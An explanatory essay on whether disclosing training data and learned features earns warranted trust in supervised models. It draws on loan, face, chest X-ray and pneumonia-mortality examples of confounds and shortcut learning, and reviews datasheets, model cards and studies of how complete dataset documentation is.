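# Transparency about training data and learned features as a basis for trust in supervised AI systems

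## Supervised models, disclosure and trust

A supervised model is a computer program that learns to make predictions from examples, each labelled with the correct answer. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to identify scans that show disease. A training procedure, rather than a person, derives the decision rule from the examples, and the result is often too large or too tangled for a person to read. A common proposal is therefore that makers should disclose what data they trained the model on and which features it uses, so that people have grounds to trust it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has formally adopted a version of this idea. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, as updated in May 2024, organisations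 behind AI systems should give plain information, where feasible and useful, about the sources of data and the factors and logic that led to a decision, so that the people affected can understand and challenge the decision.

### A loan model, from training to use

Lending Club was an American company through which individuals lent money to one another. Its public records cover 2,260,701 loans from 2007 to 2018. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses the 1,331,863 loans that borrowers had either repaid in full or defaulted on. Borrowers had repaid about 80% of these. The paper keeps six of the 150 pieces of information on each loan: the borrower's monthly income and credit score, the interest rate, the amount, the number of months to repay, and the monthly instalment. These six are the input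 features, and the label is whether the borrower defaulted.

To train an ordinary supervised model on such records, a developer first sets aside some of the loans, perhaps one in five. The training procedure compares the model's predictions for the remaining loans with their labels and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustment brings little gain. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, the settings are the questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain figure. In a neural network they are numerical weights, sometimes millions of them. The developer then runs the finished model on the held-out loans and counts how often it is right. This test is needed because a model that had merely memorised its training loans would score well on them. After this test, the lender applies the model to new applicants, whose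 labels are not yet known.

A good score on held-out data is weaker evidence than it looks. If 80% of loans are repaid, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody scores 80% and catches no defaults. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, list what a user has to assume before taking test results as a guide to later performance: the labels are correct, the cases are representative, conditions have not changed much since the data was collected, and the measure captures what the user cares about. The loan records may not be representative, because they contain outcomes only for people who got a loan, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

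The developer supplies the six input features, but the model can learn its own patterns from them. Training might lead it to associate default with a large instalment relative to income, but only for borrowers with middling credit scores. Such a pattern is a learned feature, whether or not anybody intended it. Input features and learned features differ more for text and images, where the raw input is just words or pixels. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a reader who expects that a text classifier will not base its decisions on the number of commas. If comma counts happened to correlate with the labels in the training data, the model could learn to use them, and an accurate list of its input features would still contain only the text.

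### What makers can disclose, and to whom

The maker of the loan model can disclose three kinds of information. It can describe the training data, including where the loans came from, how many there were, which years they cover and who is missing. It can describe which features the model uses in general. Jakubik and colleagues showed some of their participants this kind of information, as an importance score for each of the six input features, scaled to sum to 100%. Or it can explain one decision, such as why a particular applicant was refused. Researchers call an account of the whole system global and an account of one output local. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) illustrates the local kind with a person who asks why the algorithm produced a particular risk score for them. (XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops such accounts.) One kind of disclosure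 cannot replace another. Income may matter a great deal across all applicants yet play no part in a refusal based on the credit score alone, and a reader could not learn from either fact that the data left out everyone the lender had turned down.

People who use these systems ask all three sorts of question. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and sorted users' questions into nine categories, including separate ones for the training data, how the model works overall and why it made a given prediction. Questions about training data came up most when people were starting to use a system. Users wanted to know the sample size, the likely biases, what was missing, and whether the data covered critical subgroups. About two thirds of the products offered some description of the data or the algorithm, while 37.5% explained individual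 decisions. These are designers' reports from one company, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

People need different answers depending on their role. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) divides stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the loan case, the user is the loan officer, who needs to know whether the model's recommendation is wrong for this applicant. The applicant is the affected party and needs reasons specific enough to dispute. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the two also face different risks from the same model, since the officer fears a default and the applicant fears an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. A developer wants to find and repair faults, which usually requires the data themselves and extensive technical detail. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates this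 aim from the decision-maker's aim of forming appropriate trust. An auditor, who checks the system for a regulator or certifying body, needs enough evidence to test the maker's statements against a standard. If the maker reports only overall accuracy, the auditor cannot see what share of actual defaults the model catches.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers have written about calibrating people's trust in machines since the 1980s, yet *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust. The most influential account, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or machine, expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a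 behaviour, in this case following the model's recommendation. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. A hurried officer may follow advice they doubt, and another may ignore advice they trust because checking the file is easy.

Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, and cannot trust it, because it has neither goodwill nor commitments. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, concede that this may be correct but reply that people still treat AI systems as things one can trust. Lee and See's definition of trust does not depend on settling this dispute, because it requires only uncertainty and something at stake.

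A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and behaves, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See describe cases of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust also needs to be more than right on average. Lee and See ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and whether it is specific to particular functions and situations. An officer who has the same moderate trust in every recommendation, including those for applicants unlike any in the training data, cannot tell which ones to override.

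Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an officer trusts the loan model because its screens look professional, and the model happens to be good, the officer's trust may be at the right level. But it is unwarranted, because it would have been just as high for a bad model with the same screens. One could test this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. They also argue that trust is always in something specific, which they call a contract. A person can trust a model to be accurate on average without trusting it to treat racial groups equally, and evidence that it meets one contract may not be evidence that it meets the other.

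None of these definitions makes more trust a goal in itself, and a small table shows why. The names for the four outcomes come from Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Over-reliance and under-reliance are the older terms, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) traces them through 22 experiments.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides the advice |
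|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Jakubik and colleagues gave each participant 12 loan applications, each with a recommendation, of which 8 were right and 4 were wrong. A loan officer who follows 8 of the 12 recommendations has a reliance rate of 66.7%, whichever 8 they are. If they are the 8 right ones, all 12 decisions are correct. If they are the 4 wrong ones and 4 of the right ones, only 4 decisions (33.3%) are correct. Let *a* be the share of cases where the advice is right, *r* the share where the officer follows it, and *x* the share where both hold. With two options to choose between, the share of correct decisions is *x* + (1 − *a*) − (*r* − *x*), or 1 − *a* − *r* + 2*x*. Raising *r* therefore helps only if *x* rises by more than half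 as much. Following all 12 recommendations would give 8 correct decisions, which is four fewer than in the first case and four more than in the second.

High trust ratings on a user questionnaire are poor evidence of success. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice.

### From transparency to trust in five links

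People cannot observe trustworthiness directly. According to the trustworthiness assessment model of Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, they infer it from cues, which may be anything from a reported accuracy figure to a company logo. Whether they infer correctly depends on four conditions. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with trustworthiness, and it must be available to the person, who must detect it and then interpret and weigh it properly. The paper gives training data as one example. The quality of a training set may be a relevant cue, but users may have no access to it, or it may be behind a link too faint for them to notice.

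The model also allows for people with different standards. A novice might reasonably accept a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better unaided might want 95%. A system can also be trustworthy for one person but not for another with the same standard. If two people both want 90% accuracy in detecting melanoma, and the system reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the person with light skin.

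Applied to disclosure, and with the truth of the record made an explicit condition, this yields a chain of five links from transparency to trust:

1. The record of the training data and features is true and complete.
2. The maker discloses it to the people who need it.
3. The reader understands it.
4. It tells the reader how the model will behave.
5. The reader's trust then moves in the right direction.

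The argument that transparency earns trust needs every one of these. An accurate record can't change people's minds if they never see it, and a clear, public record that is false misleads them. Schlicker and colleagues cite Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data as a case of deliberate deception. Honest makers also leave things out, for brevity or to protect trade secrets and privacy, and the OECD accepts in the commentary on its principle that transparency does not in general extend to sharing proprietary datasets.

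It is easy to confuse understanding a record with being able to predict the model from it. An applicant may understand that the lender trained its model on 1.3 million loans and still not know how the model will treat an irregular income. For trust based on a model's reasoning, Jacovi and colleagues require that the user understand the process the model actually follows and that this process match what the user already considers sound reasoning. A layperson with no view on what sound credit assessment looks like cannot gain this kind of trust even from a decision tree small enough to read in full. Such a person can rely on an expert who has examined the system, but then the expert has to understand the record and the applicant has to have good reason to trust the expert.

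An honest disclosure about a poor model ought to lower trust in it, and Jacovi and colleagues count raising users' distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explanation. Commercial aims can conflict with this. Liao and colleagues note that product teams mostly worry about users who trust a system too little, and look to explanations to improve adoption. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretability raises trust at all as mixed. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which 240 people judged used-car prices, showing more of the system's workings made participants follow its advice more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors.

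## How the composition of training data shapes what a model learns

A record of the training data can help people predict a model's behaviour only if the data largely determine that behaviour. The reason to think they do is that training reduces the model's average error on the training examples, and any pattern that predicts their labels can help reduce it, whether or not the developer intended it. Which patterns predict the labels depends on the dataset's composition, meaning who and what it includes, in what proportions and with which labels. Someone who knows the composition should therefore be able to predict some of the model's mistakes.

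### A worked example with 1,000 faces

Suppose a developer wants a model that tells happy faces from sad ones, and has 1,000 labelled photographs of people from two groups, A and B.

| | Happy | Sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

People in group A are no happier than people in group B. The link between group and emotion exists only because of how these photographs were collected. Researchers call this kind of unintended link between a label and something irrelevant to it a confound. The photographs also contain a legitimate cue, the mouth. In both groups, 85% of the happy people smile and 15% of the sad people do.

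A model that used only the mouth would be right 85% of the time. A model that used only the group, and answered "happy" for A and "sad" for B, would be right for 900 of the 1,000 photographs, or 90%. The best model uses both cues. Let *g* be +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let *m* be +1 for a smile and −1 otherwise. The log-odds of happy are the natural logarithm of the probability that the face is happy divided by the probability that it is sad. Because the mouth is equally reliable in both groups, the evidence from the two cues simply adds up on this scale:

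log-odds of happy = 2.197*g* + 1.735*m*

The weight on group is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197, and the weight on the mouth is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. Because the weight on group is larger, group always determines the answer, and the mouth changes only the model's confidence. For a smiling face from group B, the log-odds are −2.197 + 1.735 = −0.462, which is a 39% chance of being happy, so the model answers "sad". Counting gives the same figure. About 42.5 of the 50 happy people in group B smile, as do about 67.5 of the 450 sad ones, and 42.5 out of 110 is 39%. The estimate is correct for these photographs but unreliable for people in group B elsewhere.

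Testing the model on held-out photographs from the same collection would not expose the fault, because those photographs contain the same confound and the model would again score about 90%. It would misclassify every sad person from group A and every happy person from group B, and no one else. On photographs in which group and emotion are unrelated, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while a model that used only the mouth would still reach 85%. A learned feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

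The developer could truthfully describe this dataset as half A and half B, and as half happy and half sad. A reader who saw only these balanced totals would have no reason to worry, because the problem is visible only in the joint table, which breaks down the labels by group. A datasheet (a structured record of how a dataset was made and what it contains) would need to include that table to warn readers.

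### Confounds in medical images

Hospitals can matter in the same way as the groups in the face example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

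The network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two systems combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower within each training system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined AUC was so high because the network could score Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

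To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
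| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the balanced set scored lowest on patients from the original hospitals and highest on patients from Indiana. A buyer who compared the models only at the original hospitals would have chosen the one that did worst elsewhere. Only 39 Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label, so the scores in the last column have wide margins of error and the differences between them are uncertain. The drop in score from the original hospitals to Indiana is better established, since it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

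Age can also be a confound, but it is harder to judge because some diseases become more common with age. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) examined six image models on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Sharma removed the information about age and sex from each model's internal representations of the images, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. Accuracy, measured by AUC, fell in all 12 tests, by up to 0.09. This could mean that the models treated older-looking eyes as diseased, or that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways and the models were picking up real signs of disease.

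To distinguish shortcuts from biology, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of nearly the same age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the procedure. In some tests a small loss remained, but it disappeared after matching on sex as well. An auditor who considered only age would have mistaken that remaining loss for biology. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect. The largest initial losses came from PAPILA, a set of 420 eyes in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. A reader could have seen this difference in a table of age against diagnosis. PAPILA yielded only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex, so its result is less certain than the others.

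Medical findings can also confound one another. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines models that infer a tumour's molecular features from microscope images. The study analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). Mutations in the BRAF gene, for instance, often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can learn to predict the mutation from a combination of such cues, and then become unreliable for patients who have one without the other. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within subgroups, such as tumours that all had the instability. Even the main reported accuracy,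 just over 80%, was only modestly better than the roughly 75% achieved using tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

### Groups that are missing or rare

A small group has little effect on a model's average error. If the group makes up 4.4% of the training examples, getting a third of them wrong adds only about 1.5 percentage points to that average, so training gains little by doing better on them. The 4.4% figure is the share of darker-skinned women in IJB-A, a US government set of face images for testing software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A had lighter skin, as did 86.2% of those in Adience, another common test set.

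Gender Shades then assembled a more balanced set of photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined their skin types. The study ran three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, and measured the share of each group that each one misclassified.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
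|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

As with the faces and emotions above, separate totals for skin type and gender would have hidden that Face++ had difficulty with darker skin only among women. It did about equally well on darker- and lighter-skinned men.

Image quality might have caused the difference, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. This is good evidence that the programs had unequal error rates and that image quality does not fully explain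 them.

*Gender Shades* is weaker evidence about the training data than about the programs' errors. None of the three companies whose programs it tested described their training data, so nobody outside could check whether darker-skinned women were rare in it. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not be the whole cause, and that the data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender associated with skin colour. The companies could have helped settle the question by disclosing the composition of their data, but outsiders discovered the unequal errors without that disclosure, by testing the programs.

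### Labels that record something else

An accurate label can still be the wrong thing for a model to learn from. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, which consisted of readable rules, included a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The label recorded deaths among patients who had received this care, but the project wanted to know who would be in danger without it. A hospital that followed the model might have sent asthmatic patients home.

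The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method with one weight for each input feature. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they could have corrected for it. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its developers could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

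Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They used a model whose parts can each be plotted and inspected. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same explanation applies. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a routine kidney measure, had not been tested, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

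This case counts against the idea that disclosing composition is enough. A table of asthma against deaths would have been accurate, and it would have appeared to support the model. Readers would also have needed to know how hospitals treated these patients and to see why it mattered. The label is still suitable for some purposes. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that the same model would be good for a health insurer, which presumably cares about outcomes under normal treatment, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on care.

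Labels can also differ in strictness. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned the disease as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two systems used. Some of the gap between the 34.2% and 1.2% pneumonia rates may therefore reflect differences in labelling rather than in how many people had the disease.

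### Data from another time or place

Even data that are complete and correctly labelled for one setting may mislead in another. Zech and colleagues also trained networks that each used data from a single hospital system. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, although the small number of cases there could have hidden a decline. The patients differed in many ways, including average age, which was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients.

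The same problem arises as time passes. The asthma pattern holds only as long as hospitals keep sending asthmatics to intensive care. The Lending Club records end in 2018, so a lender that trained a model on them today would assume that income and interest rates still relate to default as they did then. Dates and places are easy to disclose and understand, and users can compare them with their own situation, but the comparison does not show which differences matter.

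### How far composition predicts behaviour

In the face example, suppose the mouth matched the true emotion 95% of the time instead of 85%. Its weight would rise to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, which is more than the 2.197 for group. The model would then follow the mouth in every case and be right 95% of the time, whether or not group and emotion were related. Yet the joint table would be the same, because it shows only how useful the shortcut is. The model's behavior also depends on how useful the legitimate cues are.

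The model must also be able to pick up the irrelevant attribute from its input. *Data AUDIT* (2023) proposes screening medical image datasets on these two grounds. An attribute's utility is how much information it gives about the label, and its detectability is how readily a model can find it in the image. In the original face example, knowing the emotion of a face takes one bit of information, of which the group supplies 0.53 and the mouth 0.39. Across hundreds of trained models, the method reliably identified artefacts that led to bias, including some that were almost imperceptible. This supports the view that composition predicts behaviour. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents a later version of the method and treats its results as hypotheses about which attributes are risky, which somebody still has to test on the model.

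A model may make little use of a shortcut available in its training data. Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do, so a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut. But *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to diagnose a single disease contain about as much racial information as a model trained on ordinary photographs, and concludes that they use this shortcut little, if at all. Earlier researchers had found that diagnostic models missed disease more often in Black patients, but these disparities tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and how common each disease is.

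A dataset that looks balanced can also produce a biased model. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects in photographs of people from COCO, a large public collection. They then trained a second model to predict whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from the list of objects alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second model was right 67.7% of the time when given the correct labels, because some objects appear more often with one gender, and 70.5% of the time when given the network's predictions.

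Because the network makes mistakes, Wang and colleagues made the comparison fair by adding random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. Gender could be guessed correctly from those labels only 60.5% of the time, so the network had amplified the link to gender by about 10 percentage points. The researchers then removed photographs until men and women appeared almost equally often with every object. The labels now revealed almost nothing about gender, but the amplification was still 10.4 points. In a second collection, which shows people's actions, amplification went from 20.5 to 21.6 points after similar balancing.

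The proposed explanation is that a dataset can't be balanced for features that nobody has labelled. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, that children often appear in the cooking scenes, and that no label mentions children. A network could learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the network will then predict cooking in too many pictures of women. Balancing COCO reduced the share of correct guesses of gender from the network's predictions from 70.5% to 63.2%. One limitation of the experiment is that balancing also cut the training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156 and made the network less accurate. Another is that being able to guess gender from a network's output does not necessarily mean that the network makes more errors on women.

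Dataset labels can omit details that matter, which is also a practical problem for disclosure. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) reports that a radiologist in training named the scanner as the main aspect of a dataset's diversity. Yet PadChest, a public set of chest X-rays, records only the scanner's manufacturer, and devices from the same manufacturer may process images differently. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network distinguished emergency department images from ward images without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers learned only later, by looking through the images by hand, that the emergency department and the wards used different makes of scanner.

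The same data can also produce different models, depending on how the maker trains them. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the original, unbalanced COCO photographs while penalising it whenever another network could work out the person's gender from the first network's internal representation. This cut the amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 and reduced accuracy only slightly. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a network trained on medical images that contained a confound, under the guidance of a "teacher" network tuned on a small set of relevant data. In many cases it did about as well as a network trained on images without the confound. Training choices can also strengthen unwanted correlations. When Sharma adjusted one of the retina models more thoroughly to the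 PAPILA images, its AUC did not change, but its glaucoma score for healthy eyes tracked the person's age almost twice as strongly.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on how much a model's predictions depend on the training data and how much on the people who build the model. About 400 engineers, most of them students at a machine learning bootcamp and the rest freelancers, each built a model to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the biographical details in a job application. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data with realistic flaws in who was included, and another received data without those flaws. The other two received the flawed data with a reminder about bias, and one of these also got a plain-language guide to correcting for it. The researchers then checked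 8.2 million predictions against the real scores of 20,000 people.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data, which is a reason to disclose the data's composition. But about a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made the models more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of the results may be specific to this setting. Still, engineers with identical flawed data produced models with different amounts of bias, so a reader could not have used a description of that data to tell which models were more biased.

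## Documenting a dataset and checking the record

A reader can use a dataset's composition to anticipate a model's mistakes only if somebody has recorded that composition truthfully and in enough detail. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for such a record in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

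### What a datasheet contains

The revised version of the form has about 50 questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, whether they are a representative sample of something larger, what the labels are, what is missing or wrong, and which groups of people appear.
- Collection: how and when the makers got the data, how they chose the sample, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
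- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the makers did to the raw data, and whether they kept the original.
- Uses: what people have used the dataset for, what else might suit it, what it should not be used for, and whether anything about its composition or collection could affect future uses.
- Distribution: who can get the dataset, and under what licence or legal restrictions.
- Maintenance: who looks after it, and how they handle errors, updates and old versions.

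Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the form's questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the process because makers would no longer have to reflect on their choices. They refined the form over about two years, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these appeared under the relevant stage of the work than in a separate section.

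The researchers also filled in a trial datasheet for a well-known dataset of film reviews that other people had compiled. They chose it for its exemplary documentation, but still had to answer some questions with "unknown".

### A datasheet for the 1,000 faces

Suppose that the link between group and emotion in the face example arose because most of the group A pictures came from wedding albums and most of the group B pictures from news coverage of disasters. The developer could truthfully give any of these answers:

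| Question, shortened | Truthful answer | Can a reader see the confound? |
|---|---|---|
| How many instances are there? | 1,000 photographs of faces | No |
| Is there a label? | Happy or sad, 500 of each | No |
| Which subpopulations are there, and how are they distributed? | 500 people from group A, 500 from group B | No |
| The same question, answered more fully | A: 450 happy, 50 sad. B: 50 happy, 450 sad | Yes |
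| Are there errors or noise? | None known; two people checked every label | No |
| How did you acquire the data? | A mostly from wedding albums, B mostly from disaster coverage | Only by working out the consequence |
| Could the composition or collection affect future uses? | Yes: group predicts emotion here, and a model may learn to use it | Yes |

The form has no question explicitly about the label counts within each group. The question about subpopulations allows either answer. The question about future uses is the most likely to reveal the problem, but the developer can answer it properly only after noticing the problem.

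Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that finding bias often requires demographic labels, which dataset makers may lack for privacy or other reasons. A developer without those labels could answer all 50 questions honestly and never mention the confound.

### What later formats add

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial remedy by combining written description with statistics that software computes from the data, including charts of one variable against another. If the dataset recorded both group and emotion, a chart of one against the other would show the confound even if the developer had never suspected it. Despite Gebru and colleagues' objection, this is a reason to automate part of the record, such as the count of each combination of label and group, though a person still has to explain how those combinations arose.

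Bender and Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, describe whose language a language dataset contains, including the speakers' dialect and the situation in which they spoke or wrote. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) illustrates why this matters with the example of a model trained on Australian speakers, which may be less accurate for users in the United States.

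*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the people who supply a dataset's labels. Its questions cover how the dataset's makers defined the labelling task, chose the labellers and the platform, and analysed the results. These questions matter most when labels depend on judgement, since groups of people may disagree about whether a remark is offensive.

Google researchers developed separate formats for documenting models and datasets. A model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its performance for different groups. A card for the face model could report errors separately for happy and sad people in each group, which would expose the shortcut without any information about the training data. Data Cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues introduced in 2022, describe datasets and explain their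 makers' decisions for readers with different levels of expertise.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the STANDING Together recommendations for health data. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, more than 350 people from 58 countries took part in four rounds of voting on the recommendations, and a consensus meeting settled the final set. They call for more open reporting of a dataset's limitations and biases. They also ask developers of AI systems to look actively for ways bias could enter during development, so that developers share responsibility with whoever published the data.

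### How complete the records are

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, provides a template for a short datasheet called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that, of 321 dataset cards researchers coded by hand, 9% had content in the section on social impact, biases and other limitations, and 18% identified who had produced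 the source data.

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites. Of these, 95% described earlier uses of the data, 19% gave collection dates, and 2% listed unsuitable uses. None had the charts of paired variables that could reveal a confound. Website design seemed to make a large difference. For example, all the OpenML pages gave licence terms, compared with 48% of the Hugging Face pages. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to whether a site's own form includes the item.

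Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,041 papers from two scientific journals that publish descriptions of datasets. Of these papers, 97.2% included recommended uses, but only 8.14% included limits on where the data apply. The researchers compared the journals with 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that encourages authors to follow documentation formats like those above.

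| Information present | Journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data apply | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Maintenance policy | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Who labelled the data | 3.56% | 2.20% |

The journal figure for social concerns covers only papers about people, and the journal figure for labellers covers only datasets that somebody had labelled. The comparison suggests that publishers' requests improve documentation, although machine learning researchers may also be more willing to discuss these matters than scientists in other fields. Almost nobody described the labellers in either setting. The figures may overstate how well the papers document their data, because the researchers counted an item as present however little detail it contained.

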